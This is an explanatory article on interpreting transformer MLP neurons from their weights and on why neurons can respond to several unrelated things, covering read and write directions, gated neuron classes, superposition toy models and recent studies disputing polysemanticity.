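Engineers choose the activation function before training, and training sets each neuron's weights. The input weights and bias determine which inputs switch the neuron on, and the output weights determine what it contributes when it is on. Researchers can inspect these numbers directly, so in principle they can learn something about a neuron without running the network.

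### A direction and a threshold

A ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b is on when its input x makes w · x greater than −b. The weights define a direction, and among inputs of equal length, w · x is largest for the one that points in that direction. The bias sets how far along that direction an input must lie before the neuron responds.

Consider two ReLU neurons with the same three inputs, each either on (1) or off (0). All the weights are 1, but one neuron has a bias of −2.5 and the other −0.5.

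| Inputs that are on | Weighted sum | Output with bias −2.5 | Output with bias −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| two | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| three | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

With a bias of −2.5, the neuron fires only when all three inputs are on, making it an all-of neuron. With a bias of −0.5, it fires when any input is on, making it an any-of neuron. Both read the same direction but fire at very different rates. If each input is independently on 20 percent of the time, the all-of neuron fires 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of the time and the any-of neuron 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8 percent. With a bias of −1.5, the neuron would fire when at least two inputs are on, which happens 10.4 percent of the time.

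The activations also carry different information. When the all-of neuron fires, every input must be on, but when the any-of neuron outputs 0.5, exactly one of the three inputs is on and the output doesn't show which. With negative weights, a neuron can fire only when a particular input is off. For example, a neuron with weights of 1, 1 and −2 and a bias of −1.5 fires only when the first two inputs are on and the third is off.

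An MLP neuron in a transformer reads the residual stream, whose axes have little meaning individually, so you can learn almost nothing from a single input weight. The dot product between the neuron's read direction w and a feature's direction is more useful. If a feature adds the vector d to the stream whenever it is present, it changes the neuron's sum by w · d (ignoring the rescaling operation). A neuron whose read direction has a dot product of 1 with each of three such vectors, and 0 with everything else in the stream, behaves exactly like the all-of or any-of neuron, depending on its bias.

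### Different weights, same network

A neuron's number within its layer is arbitrary, because reordering the neurons doesn't change what the network computes as long as each neuron's input and output weights move together. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) point out in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* that reordering only the output weights leaves the layer with the same read directions and the same write directions, but generally changes the function it computes. Any statistic that describes only the read directions or only the write directions would miss this change.

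A ReLU neuron's weights can also be rescaled without changing its contribution to the next layer. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying the input weights and bias by c and dividing the output weights by c has no net effect. Suppose the all-of neuron has an output weight of 2. When it fires, it outputs 0.5 and contributes 1 to the next layer. If c is 10, the input weights become 10, the bias −25 and the output weight 0.2, so the neuron outputs 5 and still contributes 1. Comparing the raw activations of two ReLU neurons therefore doesn't show which matters more. GELU and Swish lack this exact symmetry. GELU(2) is about 1.95, while twice GELU(1) is about 1.68.

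In a gated neuron, the output weights multiply Swish(x_gate) · x_in. Flipping the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights changes the sign of the activation but not what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in the language model OLMo-7B has been reported with both signs. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) lists its extreme activations as 5.12 and −3.48. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting gated neurons, lists them as 3.48 and −5.12. Both are correct, because the sign of the activation is a matter of convention unless the sign of the output weights is also known.

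### What a neuron writes

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents an MLP layer as a key-value memory, which compares a query with a list of keys and returns a blend of the values stored under the keys that match. A neuron's read direction corresponds to the key, its write direction to the value, and its activation to the strength of the match. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed that each key captures one or more patterns in the preceding text, and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. Key-value memories usually apply softmax, which forces the match strengths to sum to 1, but MLP neurons have no such constraint, so many can contribute fully at once.

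To find which tokens a write direction v promotes, researchers multiply it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which converts the final residual stream into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, W_U v approximates the neuron's direct effect on every logit, per unit of activation. Oh and colleagues report that the tokens found this way match the contexts that activate the neuron far more often than chance would predict.

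Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found recurring patterns in these effects. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leave most others alone. One raises the logits of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Suppression neurons lower the logits of a set, such as tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two, for example by promoting tokens that begin with a space and suppressing those that don't. Prediction neurons become more common from about halfway through the network, but the balance shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons near the very end. The pattern was consistent across five versions of GPT-2 medium trained from different random weights, and largely the same in five models from another family, Pythia.

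Some neurons have an important effect even though they contribute little directly to the logits. Neuron 945 in the last layer of one GPT-2 model had unusually large weights, yet W_U v varied less across tokens than for any other neuron in the model. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that it worked through the rescaling operation before the unembedding, which divides the stream by a measure of its size. Adding a long vector in a direction that W_U maps to nearly zero makes the stream larger, so the rescaling shrinks all the logits together. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, softmax gives the first a probability of 88 percent. Halving both logits reduces this to 73 percent without changing which token ranks first.

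The researchers tested this idea by fixing the neuron's activation at progressively larger values and comparing the results with those for 20 random neurons. The divisor grew sharply and the predictions became less certain, while the rank of the correct token hardly changed. They called the neuron an entropy neuron. A neuron in the previous layer that writes in nearly the opposite direction made the predictions more certain. The experiment shows that these neurons can change the model's confidence, but the researchers caution that it does not establish that they are a general mechanism for expressing uncertainty. In some cases, raising the entropy neuron's activation reduced entropy.

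Other neurons regulate attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that move information between tokens. A head must distribute a fixed total of attention, and it can have almost no effect by directing all of it to the first token of the text. In the median head of one GPT-2 model, the output from that token was about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens. Some neurons write a direction that makes a later head attend more to the first token, which reduces that head's output. Deleting one such neuron's contribution from a head's input made the head attend less to the first token and increased its output.

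Gurnee and colleagues compare all these neurons to motor neurons, because they are easier to understand as performing an action than as representing a property of the input. A suppression neuron's action can differ from what its activation indicates about the input. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years fires much more often when the next token is a year. Its activation is therefore a sign that a year is plausible, although its write direction alone would suggest that it represents "not a year". The researchers suggest that prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens act as an ensemble whose combined estimate is more accurate than any single neuron's.

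These roles cover only a small share of neurons. When Gerstner and Schütze applied similar definitions to OLMo-7B, only 2,735 of its 352,256 neurons fit one. The exact count depends on their thresholds, but most neurons do not act mainly on the logits. Oh and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 405-million-parameter model with GELU neurons, which they trained three times from different random weights. For each neuron, they examined the contexts in which it fired and its effects on the logits and on neurons in later layers. Only about one in 12 moved the logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the top two tokens, and five in six of these were in the last quarter of the layers. Seven in ten barely moved the logits and instead changed the input to later neurons. Translating a write direction into tokens is therefore informative mainly near the end of a network.

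### Comparing a neuron's input and output

Gerstner and Schütze's method applies to every neuron and uses only its weights. It compares the direction the neuron reads with the direction it writes. A neuron that writes roughly what it reads strengthens something already in the stream, and one that writes the opposite weakens it.

A gated neuron has a gate vector w_gate, a linear input vector w_in and an output vector w_out. The researchers compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. They treated any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 as approximately zero. The sign of the cosine between w_in and w_out is meaningful because flipping both vectors leaves it unchanged. The same flip reverses the sign of the cosine between w_gate and w_out, so the researchers used only its absolute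 value. This produces six classes, and the last column of the table gives the share of OLMo-7B's neurons in each.

| Class | Cosine of w_in and w_out | Size of the cosine of w_gate and w_out | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
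| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

Suppose one direction in the stream means that the next token is *review*. In an enrichment neuron, all three vectors might lie along that direction, so the neuron detects *review* and adds more of it. In a depletion neuron, w_out points the opposite way, so the neuron removes some of what it detected.

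In a conditional enrichment neuron, w_in and w_out might lie along *review* while w_gate reads the verb direction. When the stream indicates a verb, the neuron strengthens the stream's existing tendency towards or away from *review*. A conditional depletion neuron weakens that tendency. In a proportional change neuron, w_gate and w_out lie along *review* and w_in reads the verb direction. If *review* is present, the neuron adds or subtracts *review* in proportion to how strongly the stream indicates a verb. An orthogonal output neuron writes to a direction that neither w_in nor w_gate reads.

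The classes do not depend directly on the third cosine, between w_gate and w_in. For example, if the gate vector is (1, 0), the linear input vector is (0, 1) and the output vector is (1, 1), the output vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each input vector, even though the two input vectors are at right angles. The researchers counted such a neuron as enrichment but labelled it "atypical", and the shares in the table include atypical neurons.

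They described 0.5 as a fairly permissive cutoff, and it is in the sense that only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input vector at that cosine, so most of what the neuron writes lies in other directions. But two random vectors in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the size of OLMo-7B's, typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so chance can't explain why more than a third of the neurons exceed 0.5.

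The study covered 12 models from six families (Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo, Qwen and Yi), with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, which the researchers considered representative, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction that they also read. This share rose to half in layers 7 to 11 of 28, where over 80 percent of these neurons belonged to the conditional enrichment class. Fewer neurons did this in the last layers, and those that did were often proportional change or depletion neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative at the end.

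Even in the early-middle layers, the cosines were rarely close to 1. Gerstner and Schütze infer that most of these neurons add something new but related to what they read. For example, a neuron that detects *Ireland* might write *Dublin*. Language models seem to recall facts partly by first adding related attributes to the representation of a subject, and the researchers propose that enrichment neurons add many of these attributes. They also propose that the depletion neurons in the last layers remove attributes that are irrelevant to the next prediction. Both ideas fit the layers where the neurons occur, but the study did not test them by switching neurons off.

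The researchers also found that w_gate and w_in are nearly at right angles to each other in most neurons. Two vectors at right angles can still detect the same concept, and in some neurons they do, which the researchers call double checking. Suppose a concept lies along (1, 1), with w_gate = (1, 0) and w_in = (0, 1). The two weight vectors are at right angles, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. If both vectors were (1, 0), the neuron could respond strongly to any input with a positive first coordinate, which is half the plane. With the two different vectors, a strong positive response requires both coordinates to be positive, which is a quarter of the plane.

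For example, one of OLMo-7B's orthogonal output neurons has gate and linear input vectors with a cosine of −0.03, but both correspond to words such as *here*. Two weight vectors can therefore be nearly at right angles and still have related meanings. The neuron promotes *there*, and its largest activation in a sample of 20 million tokens came after the words "here or". The researchers chose their examples from the last layers because they expected neurons there to be interpretable, so it is unclear how common double checking is elsewhere.

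Neurons in ungated models look different. Oh and colleagues found that 83 percent of the neurons in their 405-million-parameter model wrote against what they read, compared with half before training. The opposition was strongest in the middle of the network. They counted any negative relation, however weak, and used a neuron's average sensitivity to its input instead of its raw input weights, so their figure is not directly comparable with the shares in the table. But the contrast with the positive median in the early-middle layers of gated models is too large to come from the method alone. Gerstner and Schütze also note that neurons resembling their depletion class occur mostly in the earlier layers of GPT-2. Findings about neurons in one architecture may therefore not apply to another.

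Oh and colleagues also showed that training creates the match between a neuron's input and output. They interrupted training, shuffled the write directions among the neurons of each layer and let training continue. The read directions hardly moved, while each write direction turned towards the one its new neuron would have had without the shuffle. After the three earliest interruptions, the model recovered its full performance although the write directions had turned only about halfway (a cosine of roughly 0.5). More than one pairing therefore works equally well. It is still unknown why most neurons in these models oppose what activates them.

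### Which earlier components set a neuron's activation

In principle, a neuron's activation depends on thousands of earlier neurons and attention outputs. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many of them it takes to reproduce the activation. They wrote the neuron's sum as

z = (Σₛ cₛ (w · uₛ)) / Z + b

where cₛ is the activation of an earlier component s, uₛ is its write direction and Z is the divisor from the rescaling operation. Each component contributes a separate term, and the researchers ranked components by how much their terms vary across inputs:

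relevance of s = (w · uₛ)² × variance of (cₛ / Z)

A component ranks highly if its write direction aligns with the neuron's read direction and its activation varies a lot. For example, a component with a dot product of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01 scores 0.0025, while one with a dot product of 0.2 and a variance of 1 scores 0.04. The second component ranks higher, despite being less aligned, because its activation varies more.

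For every MLP neuron in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Knittel and Pfister kept the highest-ranked earlier components and replaced the rest with their average activations. They then tested whether the altered sum still separated tokens that clearly activated the neuron (above 0.5) from the others. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random active token gets a higher sum than a random inactive one; guessing scores 0.5. Keeping the top 5 percent of components gave scores above 0.9 in most layers, while keeping a random 25 percent gave only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers. In the first layer, the top 1 percent was nearly enough, because neurons there depend mostly on the current token and its position.

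These subsets are a small share of the earlier components but still contain many of them. A neuron in the middle of GPT-2 small has more than 20,000 earlier components, so 5 percent is over a thousand. Fewer are active on any one input. Knittel and Pfister estimate that if 5 percent of neurons are active at a time and 10 percent are relevant, only about 0.5 percent contribute meaningfully. When they counted only the top 5 or 15 percent of earlier activations in each layer as active, the scores barely changed.

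They also applied the restriction to every neuron in every layer at once, so that errors could accumulate. Removing the least relevant quarter of each neuron's inputs hardly affected the model's predictions, whereas removing a random quarter noticeably harmed them. Under tighter restrictions, the predictions worsened, and choosing components separately for each neuron gradually lost its advantage over keeping the most variable ones. The advantage disappeared when between 10 and 5 percent of components were kept in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15 percent in the larger two, and between 25 and 15 percent in Qwen. The study shows that a small subset is sufficient, but not that each member is necessary, since an even smaller subset might be enough. The largest model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters.

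The same approach can trace connections from neurons to attention heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined five heads in GPT-2 that help it continue repeated text, and used the weights to rank neurons by how strongly they could influence these heads. Replacing the activations of the top 1,000 neurons (2.7 percent of the total) with their averages removed 19.5 percent of the benefit GPT-2 gets from repetition, while doing the same to random sets of 1,000 neurons removed 0.1 percent. Replacing those of only the top 100 removed less than 1 percent. The ranking was therefore informative, but the influence was spread over hundreds of neurons, so interpreting a handful of them would not explain the heads.

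### What the weights leave out

Knittel and Pfister tested the weights alone by ranking components only by the size of w · uₛ. The results were close to those of the full method in three of the GPT-2 models, but adding the variances clearly helped in GPT-2 medium and Qwen, particularly when few components remained. Weights show how strongly one component could affect another, but not how often the first is active or what else is present when it is.

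A large weight can even connect things that never occur together. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* multiplies the matrices along each path through a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters to find the total weight connecting, for instance, an input token to an output token. The largest such weight from the token "IN" promoted "utions", although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training data. The likely cause is superposition, since thousands of tokens share a stream of only 256 dimensions.

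The researchers estimated how much each weight changed the model's predictions on real text. The weight from "IN" to "utions" had about a thousandth of the effect of the most influential weights from "IN", which led to plausible capitalised endings, such as the final "E" of ACETYLCHOLINE. Across the model, both large and small weights were sometimes useful and sometimes harmful. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect barely worsened the predictions. These weights connected tokens, positions and learned features rather than individual neurons, but dot products between neurons pass through the same kind of crowded stream.

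The OLMo-7B neuron published with both signs shows how a neuron's weights can be misleading. In the *GLUScope* version, its output weights promote *again*, and both its gate and linear input vectors point away from *again*. Because the two input vectors are similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected x_gate and x_in to have the same sign on most tokens, which would make the activation positive. On 20 million tokens of the model's training text, however, x_gate was positive and x_in negative 67.7 percent of the time, so the activation was usually negative. These negative activations tended to come before adverbs such as *meanwhile* and *instead*.

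The neuron's connection with *again* appeared only when both x_gate and x_in were negative, on about 17 percent of tokens. Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, so its product with x_in is positive and the neuron adds some *again* to the stream. The strongest of these activations occurred where *again* was a likely next word, such as after *once*. They never exceeded 1.58, so a list of the neuron's most extreme activations would have missed them. A researcher had to learn from the weights what to look for before using the activations to find when it happened.

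The all-of and any-of neurons show why no analysis of weights could remove this dependence on data. Suppose their three inputs detect wheels, windscreens and headlights. If every photograph shows either a whole car or no part of one, the three inputs are always on or off together, so both neurons fire on the same photographs and detect cars. If the photographs are close-ups that never show more than one part, the all-of neuron never fires and the any-of neuron detects car parts, although the weights and biases are the same as before. If each part appears in 20 percent of the photographs, the any-of neuron fires on 20 percent of the whole-car set and 60 percent of the close-ups, compared with 48.8 percent when the parts appear independently. How often a neuron fires and what its activation indicates therefore depend on which inputs occur together as well as on its weights.

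## Why one neuron can respond to several unrelated things

Some neurons respond to things that have little in common. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for both cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so some neurons serve several features. But random starting weights can also put unrelated features on one neuron, and mixing features sometimes takes less neuron activity than separating them. The features may also be more closely related than they look.

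### A small network with too many features

Elhage and colleagues tested whether training ever produces superposition by inventing data whose features they knew in advance. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

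h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that stores feature i, and the same column reads it back. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature i weighted by an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had to represent 20 features in five dimensions, and each feature was 30 percent less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the trained network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other 15. A network without the final ReLU did this at every level of sparsity, but one with the ReLU stored more than five features once they were sparse enough. The less important features were the first to share dimensions, initially in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

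### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, two features stored in a single number, shows why sparsity makes sharing worthwhile. The features s and t are each on (1) or off (0). With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the network stores h = s − t, then rebuilds s as ReLU(h) and t as ReLU(−h).

| s | t | h | Rebuilt s | Rebuilt t | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
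| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Errors occur only when both features are on. If each is on with probability p, independently of the other, the expected error is 2p². Storing only s and always rebuilding t as 0 gives an expected error of p. Rebuilding t as the constant p, the best possible guess, lowers this to p(1 − p). At p = 0.05, the expected error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 with only s stored, or 0.0475 with the best guess. Sharing gives a lower expected error than the best guess whenever p is below one third.

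This advantage depends on the ReLU. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the best linear reading of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. The two errors then add up to p(1 − p), the same total error as storing one feature and guessing the other, so sharing does not reduce the error.

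Whether sharing is better also depends on how important each feature is. If errors on t count only a tenth as much as errors on s, sharing costs 1.1p² and dropping t costs 0.1p(1 − p), so sharing is better only if p is below 1/12. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size across a range of importances and sparsities, they found abrupt boundaries between dropping the second feature, sharing the dimension and giving the second feature the whole dimension.

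*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) derives a related condition for another toy model, whose best solution can be calculated exactly. In this model, features of intermediate importance can share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. Below 3, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. An on/off feature has a kurtosis above 3 if it is on less than about 21 percent of the time or more than about 79 percent. The threshold depends on the model, but in both models it is the rare features that share dimensions.

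### Which features share, and how many can

With more dimensions, features can overlap in more complex ways. For example, three features can be represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, so each pair has a dot product of −½. If one feature is on at strength 1, taking the dot product with each vector gives 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. If two features are on at strength 1, the network recovers both at half strength. If all three are on equally, their vectors cancel and the network cannot distinguish this input from one with no features on.

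When five features are represented by directions spaced evenly around a plane, neighbouring features have a dot product of about 0.31. ReLU alone would not remove this interference because it is positive. The trained networks used a slightly negative bias to remove it and longer feature vectors to restore the strength of the active feature. Elhage and colleagues also found triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes in their larger toy models, though they suspect that this regularity is partly specific to toy models.

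A layer can store very many features in this way if few are on at once. The limit depends on how the next layer reads them. According to Shi and colleagues, if one fixed linear map must read every feature accurately, the layer's width has to grow nearly as the square of the number of features on at once. A procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations needs a width only roughly proportional to that number. A neuron in the next layer takes a weighted sum, so it is closer to the linear case, although its activation function helps remove small errors.

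Features are more likely to share a dimension if they rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues trained some toy networks on features that tended to occur together and others on features that never did. Where possible, the networks represented features that occurred together in perpendicular directions, so that they didn't interfere. Features that never occurred together did interfere, and pointed in opposite directions where possible. When there was room for only one of two features that always occurred together, the network stored their sum. The superposition hypothesis therefore predicts that the unrelated features a neuron responds to will seldom appear in the same input, which is probably true of cats and car fronts.

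So far, the model explains crowded directions but not why one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Its hidden layer has no activation function and so, like a word embedding or the residual stream, has no privileged basis. Explaining this behavior in MLP neurons requires a hidden layer with a privileged basis.

### From crowded directions to crowded neurons

Elhage and colleagues' next model added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that h = ReLU(Wx). Features now aligned with neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one of them. As features became sparser, some neurons represented several while others still represented one. But the hidden ReLU wasn't useful for this task, since the network only had to copy its input. When the researchers allowed positive biases, the network used them to keep its neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing.

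They therefore gave the network a task that needs the ReLU, outputting the absolute value of every feature, and allowed features to be negative. Each feature takes two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and a network with three features and six neurons learned this arrangement. At two neurons per feature, a network with 40 neurons has room for only 20 of its 100 features. When features were sparse, it learned to approximate the absolute value of more features than it had neurons by sharing neurons among them.

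At intermediate sparsity, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons. Many other neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, and only the weaker ones would look mixed. A researcher who checked only the top activations would probably call the neuron monosemantic.

The researchers also traced how two features could share a neuron without ruining each other's outputs. In a typical case, the neuron had input weights of 2 for feature s and −½ for feature t, and output weights of ½ for |s| and 2 for |t|. If s is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so it correctly adds 1 to |s| but wrongly adds 4 to |t|. If t is −1, its activation is ½, so it correctly adds 1 to |t| and wrongly adds only ¼ to |s|. A second neuron corrects the larger error by strongly inhibiting |t| when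 s is positive. This pushes the value for |t| below zero, and the ReLU at the output then sets it to zero.

### Computing more functions than there are neurons

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied the harder task of computing the AND of every pair of a layer's inputs. With 1,000 on/off inputs, there are 499,500 pairs. Each neuron in their design receives a random selection of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it stays off unless at least two of its inputs are on.

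Suppose there are 40,000 neurons, and each is connected to each input with probability 1/20 and a weight of 1. About 100 neurons are connected to both A and B, and the next layer estimates "A and B" by averaging their outputs. If only A and B are on, all 100 neurons output 1 and the average is 1. If A and C are on instead, only the five or so that are also connected to C output 1, so the average is about 0.05 when it should be 0. A threshold of ½ removes this interference. But if A and ten inputs other than B are on, the average rises to about 0.5 and the threshold no longer works.

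This layer computes about 12 times as many functions as it has neurons, and each neuron helps compute about 1,250 of them. Someone studying the neurons one at a time would find them too polysemantic to interpret, even though the layer as a whole follows a simple rule.

Computing features still takes far more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the number of neurons by counting weight settings. A network design that can compute any ordered list of m′ different ANDs, depending on its weights, needs a different weight setting for each of the m′! orders of the same ANDs. Specifying one of these settings takes about m′ log m′ bits. A fixed number of layers with n × n weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, provides only on the order of n² bits, so the design needs at least on the order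 of √(m′ log m′) neurons per layer. For a million ANDs, a single layer with one bit per weight would need at least 4,300 neurons.

They also built a network that comes close to this limit and makes no errors when at most two inputs are on. The table compares the main results, leaving out constant factors.

| Task | Width |
|---|---|
| Store which of m′ features are on, with few on at once | log m′ is enough |
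| Compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs | at least √(m′ log m′) |
| The same task, using Adler and Shavit's construction | √m′ · log m′ is enough |
| Compute every pairwise AND of m inputs, each with its own axis | a power of log m is enough |

The last row falls below the lower bound because it concerns one fixed task, whereas Adler and Shavit's design must handle any list. Computing all pairs takes more neurons if the inputs are in superposition. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Hänni and colleagues give the number as m^(2/3) in their abstract, while Shi and colleagues report √m for the same construction. Both figures are far below the number of pairs, about m²/2.

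These results show what weights could do, but not whether training finds such weights. Shi and colleagues describe a dispute that began when a network with 50 neurons, trained to apply ReLU to each of 100 features, did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. A later analysis found that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features into each other's targets, and that removing the mixing eliminated the advantage.

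In a corrected version, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. It handled all 100 when the researchers penalised a higher power of each error instead of the square. Powers from 2.5 to 8 all spread the errors fairly evenly across the features. Squared error gives one error of 1 the same penalty as four errors of ½, but the fourth power penalises the single large error four times as much as the four small ones combined, so it favours spreading the errors out. In the network trained with the fourth power, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. Training can therefore find computation in superposition, but it does not always do so when neurons are scarce.

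Hänni and colleagues proved that suitable random layers already make every pairwise AND readable from their activations. Being able to read "A and B" from a layer of a real network is therefore no evidence that the network learned to compute it, or that later layers use it.

### Features that share a neuron by accident

Superposition assumes a shortage of neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incidental polysemanticity* that features can share neurons even when there are enough for each to have its own. The random starting weights may give two features their strongest connection to the same neuron. Training can then strengthen both connections, and either a penalty that favours sparse activations or noise in the activations can keep both features on that neuron.

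Such collisions could be common even by chance. If 100 features were each assigned to one of 100 neurons at random, about 26 neurons would end up with two or more features and 37 with none. Even with 10,000 neurons, there would be a 39 percent chance that at least two features shared one. Real training isn't this random, since features that interfere with each other may end up on different neurons, but the example shows that a polysemantic neuron doesn't necessarily mean the layer is full.

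The same treatment can affect the two causes differently. Elhage and colleagues found that penalising hidden activations removed superposition from their toy models but increased the models' error. In the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, a similar penalty helped preserve the sharing of neurons between features.

### When separate neurons are cheaper

In 2022, James Whittington, Will Dorrell and colleagues, who were thinking mainly of brains, asked when neurons should separate features. They proved that independent features end up in separate neurons in certain linear networks if activations cannot be negative and the network is penalized for the energy of both its activity and its weights. Dorrell, Whittington and colleagues later showed that the key condition is the range of the features, in particular whether their extreme values occur together, rather than their independence.

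A small example shows how this works. Suppose that s and t each range from −1 to 1, with an average of zero, and that two neurons must represent both. Separate neurons would output s + 1 and t + 1, where the added 1 keeps them from going negative. Mixed neurons would output

(s + t)/√2 + c and (s − t)/√2 + c

The next layer can read either version with weights of the same total size. The varying parts of the two versions also use the same energy, measured as the average squared activation, so the difference in energy comes only from the constants.

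If every combination of s and t occurs, s + t can be as low as −2, so c must be √2. The squared constants then add up to 2 + 2 = 4 in the mixed version and 1 + 1 = 2 in the separate one, so separate neurons give the smaller total. If s and t are never extreme together, so that |s| + |t| is at most 1, then s + t never falls below −1 and c can be 1/√2. The squared constants in the mixed version then add up to only ½ + ½ = 1, which is less than the 2 for separate neurons, although s and t may be uncorrelated in both cases.

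Neurons can mix two features even when the network has room to represent them separately, and a change of axes would separate them. The theory suits ReLU neurons better than the gated neurons of current language models, whose activations can be strongly negative. Engineers commonly penalise large weights in training but rarely penalise large activations, so it is unclear how strongly this pressure acts on large models.

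### One pattern that looks like several

All these explanations start from the premise that the neuron's features really are unrelated. That was the standard view of the cat and car neuron. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* says this neuron "just happened to get two unrelated features attached to it". The neuron may instead respond to one pattern that its observers have missed.

In language models, a neuron that seems to represent both money and rivers may only be responding to the word *bank*. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) proposes a way to measure how much of the apparent polysemanticity of MLP neurons comes from shared word forms, which earlier studies of superposition had not checked.

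The shared item can also be in the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that helps to produce *John* in two unrelated contexts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once. This is evidence against one form of superposition. Neurons like the shared one in the absolute value network, which changed both |s| and |t| whenever it fired, seem to be rare in the language models they examined.

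The most ambitious version of this view is in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who helped write the 2020 paper on the cat and car neuron. Cammarata argued that most apparent polysemanticity results from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds others during training, each related to the earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters *iy*, then *diy*, and then *do it yourself*. The last phrase doesn't contain *iy*, so someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated.

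Cammarata also rejects the main examples of superposition in InceptionV1. The 2020 paper described a car feature that was spread over neurons for dogs and that a later layer was supposed to recover. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses that combination. If so, the example fails the requirement that later layers use a representation. According to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now explains the cat and car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars have in common.

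Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the last layer's neurons were interpretable. Cammarata then changed the architecture in ways that help deep layers learn, while keeping the size and training data the same, and 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons can't easily explain why the original layer was so hard to interpret, because the retrained layer had the same number.

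In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90 percent of these sides had one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, though it used weaker tools and an older model. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), likewise describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to summarize concisely.

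Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend on what counts as related and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A high score for strong activations is compatible with superposition, since the absolute value network also had neurons that looked clean at high activations and mixed at low ones. Because each offshoot only has to resemble the one before it, a determined observer could link almost any two responses by a chain of associations. Researchers could check this by mixing a neuron's real responses with responses from other neurons and seeing whether people can tell which belong together.

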